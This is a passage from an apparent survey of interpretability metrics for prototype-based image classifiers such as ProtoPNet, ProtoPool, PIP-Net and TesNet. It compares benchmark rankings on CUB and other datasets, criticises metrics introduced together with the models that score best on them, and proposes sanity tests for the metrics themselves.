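The remainder is a further concern because much of the information that separates the classes comes from it rather than from the parts that the factorisation found. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, three initial prototypes per class gave an accuracy of 16.4 per cent, and ten gave 28.4. Adding the remainder restored the full 75.1 per cent. The remainder can also contain negative numbers, which undermines the argument that the prototypes combine only by addition. On CUB, though, adding the remainder did not harm consistency or stability,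 and it improved both with five or ten prototypes per species.

Consistency and stability also test less of a post-hoc explanation than of a ProtoPNet explanation, since both scores use only the highest point of the heatmap. In ProtoPNet, that point determines the prototype's whole contribution, whereas in the post-hoc network every location contributes to the average. A user therefore has better reason to believe the whole heatmap in the post-hoc network than in ProtoPNet.

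Researchers could also use the decomposition to fill the "N/A" entries. With $k=1$, the only prototype is $v$ itself, and its heatmap is the ordinary class activation map. They could therefore calculate consistency and stability for any black box that averages its feature grid before a linear final layer. These scores would show whether the classifier's strongest evidence for a species consistently comes from the same body part, but not how the classifier combines several parts.

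### A comparison on four datasets

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, by Schlinge and colleagues, compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net much more broadly, but doesn't include a black box. It uses 22 interpretability metrics, 13 of them new, and covers CUB, Stanford Cars, NICO and AwA2. NICO has ten kinds of animal, with different backgrounds in training and testing. On AwA2, the models predict 49 visible attributes of animals. All models use ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the results are averages over four runs.

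PIP-Net was the most accurate model on all four datasets. It also had the most clearly separated prototypes and was the least affected by small changes in colour, noise and sharpness. On CUB, however, ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped least with the background, and ProtoPool's overlapped most. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that shared prototypes tend to fall on backgrounds because many species have similar backgrounds.

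The ranking of the models also depends on the dataset. One metric measures the length of an explanation by counting the prototypes whose similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the image.

| Model | CUB | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1,348 | 1,198 | 15.6 | 184 |
| ProtoPool | 168 | 170 | **3.4** | 88 |
| PIP-Net | **68** | **69** | 70.8 | **70** |

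PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on three datasets and by far the longest on NICO. Its explanation length hardly varies, while that of the other two models depends strongly on how many prototypes they have. The similarity functions probably also affect length. ProtoPNet's logarithmic function compresses large distances, so a prototype can still count as active when its squared distance is 100 times that of the best match.

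The models were also less accurate than in their original publications, by 5 to 10 per cent for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on birds and cars and by 8 per cent for PIP-Net. Schlinge and colleagues halved the length of ProtoPNet's and ProtoPool's prototypes and gave PIP-Net a grid of 7 by 7 locations instead of 28 by 28. They describe the study as a test of whether the claimed properties hold under imperfect training. The rankings may therefore be different when each model performs at its best.

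### Where the rankings agree

Four models appear in both Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability benchmark and Sacha and colleagues' misalignment benchmark. The table ranks them on ResNet-34, with 1 the best. The last four rows measure the effect of noise that changes only the pixels outside a prototype's displayed box.

| Measure | TesNet | ProtoPool | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
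| Consistency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Change in location (PLC) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Change in activation (PAC) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Change in rank (PRC) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fall in accuracy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

TesNet comes first on five of the six measures, so a developer choosing among these four has some reason to prefer it. But this evidence is weaker than it appears, because TesNet's similarity function makes its changes in activation look small.

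Without TesNet, much of the agreement disappears. ProtoPool scores higher than ProtoPNet on consistency, but its boxes move the most when the surroundings change. ProtoTree is last on consistency and second on change in activation. Across these three models, the rank correlation between consistency and either PLC or PAC is −0.5, though three models are too few to establish that the measures conflict.

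Consistency and stability rank the four models in the same order on ResNet-34, partly because both use the same box and keypoints. Consistency gives that order on all five backbones, but stability gives it on only three. For stability, TesNet falls to third on VGG-19, and ProtoPNet overtakes ProtoPool on DenseNet-121.

A prototype can match the same body part in every photograph and still depend on pixels outside its box, so there is no reason to expect rankings based on these two properties to agree. Averaging all six measures would hide that difference.

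### New metrics published with new models

Many of these metrics first appeared alongside a model that does well on them. Huang and colleagues introduced the consistency and stability metrics with a model that scored highest on both. Zhu and colleagues' model scored highest on their comprehensiveness score, and Lin and Wright's did on their coverage score. Sacha and colleagues published their misalignment benchmark with a training method that reduces misalignment.

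This pattern makes sense, because someone who notices that prototypes drift between body parts will want to measure the drift and then prevent it. But the same people choose the box size, the threshold and the rival models, and they can see how each choice affects their own result. A lead is more convincing once another group has tested it. When Zhu and colleagues retrained Huang and colleagues' model on newer backbones, it was still the most consistent on DINOv2 with three prototypes per species, but it lost its lead on stability to the post-hoc prototypes on four backbones.

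Later comparisons can also make a new model look better by leaving out the strongest rival. Tan and colleagues' comparison and OPAL's main table both leave out the full version of Huang and colleagues' model. Schlinge and colleagues had less to gain from their choices, because they introduced 13 metrics but no model.

### Training on the quantity that is scored

The alignment loss of Sacha and colleagues penalises changes in a prototype's activation map when everything outside the highlighted region is blacked out, which is one case of what their benchmark measures. Training and testing both use the 90th percentile of the activation map as the threshold for the region. A better misalignment score after this training is therefore expected and is weak evidence that the explanation has improved in other ways. For ProtoPNet on CUB, the loss alone nearly eliminated the change in activation, but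 it does not target accuracy on the altered photographs and did not protect it.

Huang and colleagues' results also show that training a model to improve one measure can raise it without a matching gain in others. One part of their training makes the spatial layout of the deep feature grid resemble that of an earlier layer. The table shows how much this raised both the consistency score and the similarity of the two layouts.

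| Backbone | Layout similarity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 12.4 → 70.8 | 67.5 → 70.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8 → 74.3 | 59.2 → 62.1 |
| VGG-19 | 9.8 → 30.5 | 50.4 → 56.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.9 → 47.1 | 65.3 → 68.1 |

Layout similarity rose by 21 to 58 points, while consistency rose by only 3 to 6. VGG-19 had the smallest gain in similarity but the largest gain in consistency. If Huang and colleagues had published layout similarity as their interpretability metric, the improvement would have looked much larger.

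Developers who want stable prototypes should train for stability, just as they train classifiers for accuracy. Testing on new photographs prevents a model from scoring well by memorising its training images, but the model can still score well by exploiting a weakness in the metric. A more convincing test of stability would use disturbances that were absent from training. When a prototype model is compared with a black box, both should be trained with the same augmentation, because a black box trained without noisy images will probably have less stable heatmaps than a prototype model trained with them.

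### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers can test a metric on cases where they already know the right answer, the simplest being an explanation that is obviously good or bad. Random rectangles, for example, scored well on ROAR although they contain no information about the model.

The same approach reveals a problem in the version of consistency that Schlinge and colleagues use. They record how often a prototype's box contains each of CUB's 15 body parts, and their printed formula averages these values. If each value is a share of photographs, a hypothetical prototype that marks only the beak, and does so every time, scores 1/15, while one whose box always contains the whole bird scores 1. The formula would then reward the opposite of what the metric is meant to measure. The code may calculate something else, so someone should check it.

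Researchers can also give the classifier a known cue to rely on. For example, they could add a small coloured mark to the corner of every training photograph of 100 CUB species, then train ProtoPNet and an ordinary classifier on the same images. If both models' accuracy on those species collapses when the mark is missing from the test photographs, both rely on it. An explanation that highlights the mark is then more faithful than one that highlights the bird's head, and a good faithfulness metric should score it higher for both models. Localisation metrics based on the bird's bounding box would score the head higher, as would consistency, because the mark has no keypoint. Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment already provides a less visible cue of this kind.

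A metric that ranks models also has to give equally good explanations equal scores. To test this, researchers could start with heatmaps known to be correct, replace 15, 30 and 45 per cent of each with noise, and measure how the score changes. The score should get steadily worse, and by about the same amount for every classifier. A simpler test, which the deletion score based on probabilities fails, is to divide a classifier's raw scores by 2. This changes neither the predictions nor the heatmap, so the metric should stay the same.

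A metric that passes these tests could still fail on the features of real birds. A classifier's reliance on a coloured mark in the corner of a photograph is easy to confirm because the mark is separate from everything else in the image. Reliance on a sparrow's eye ring is harder to confirm because the ring is small, sits among other useful features, and varies with them from one species to the next.
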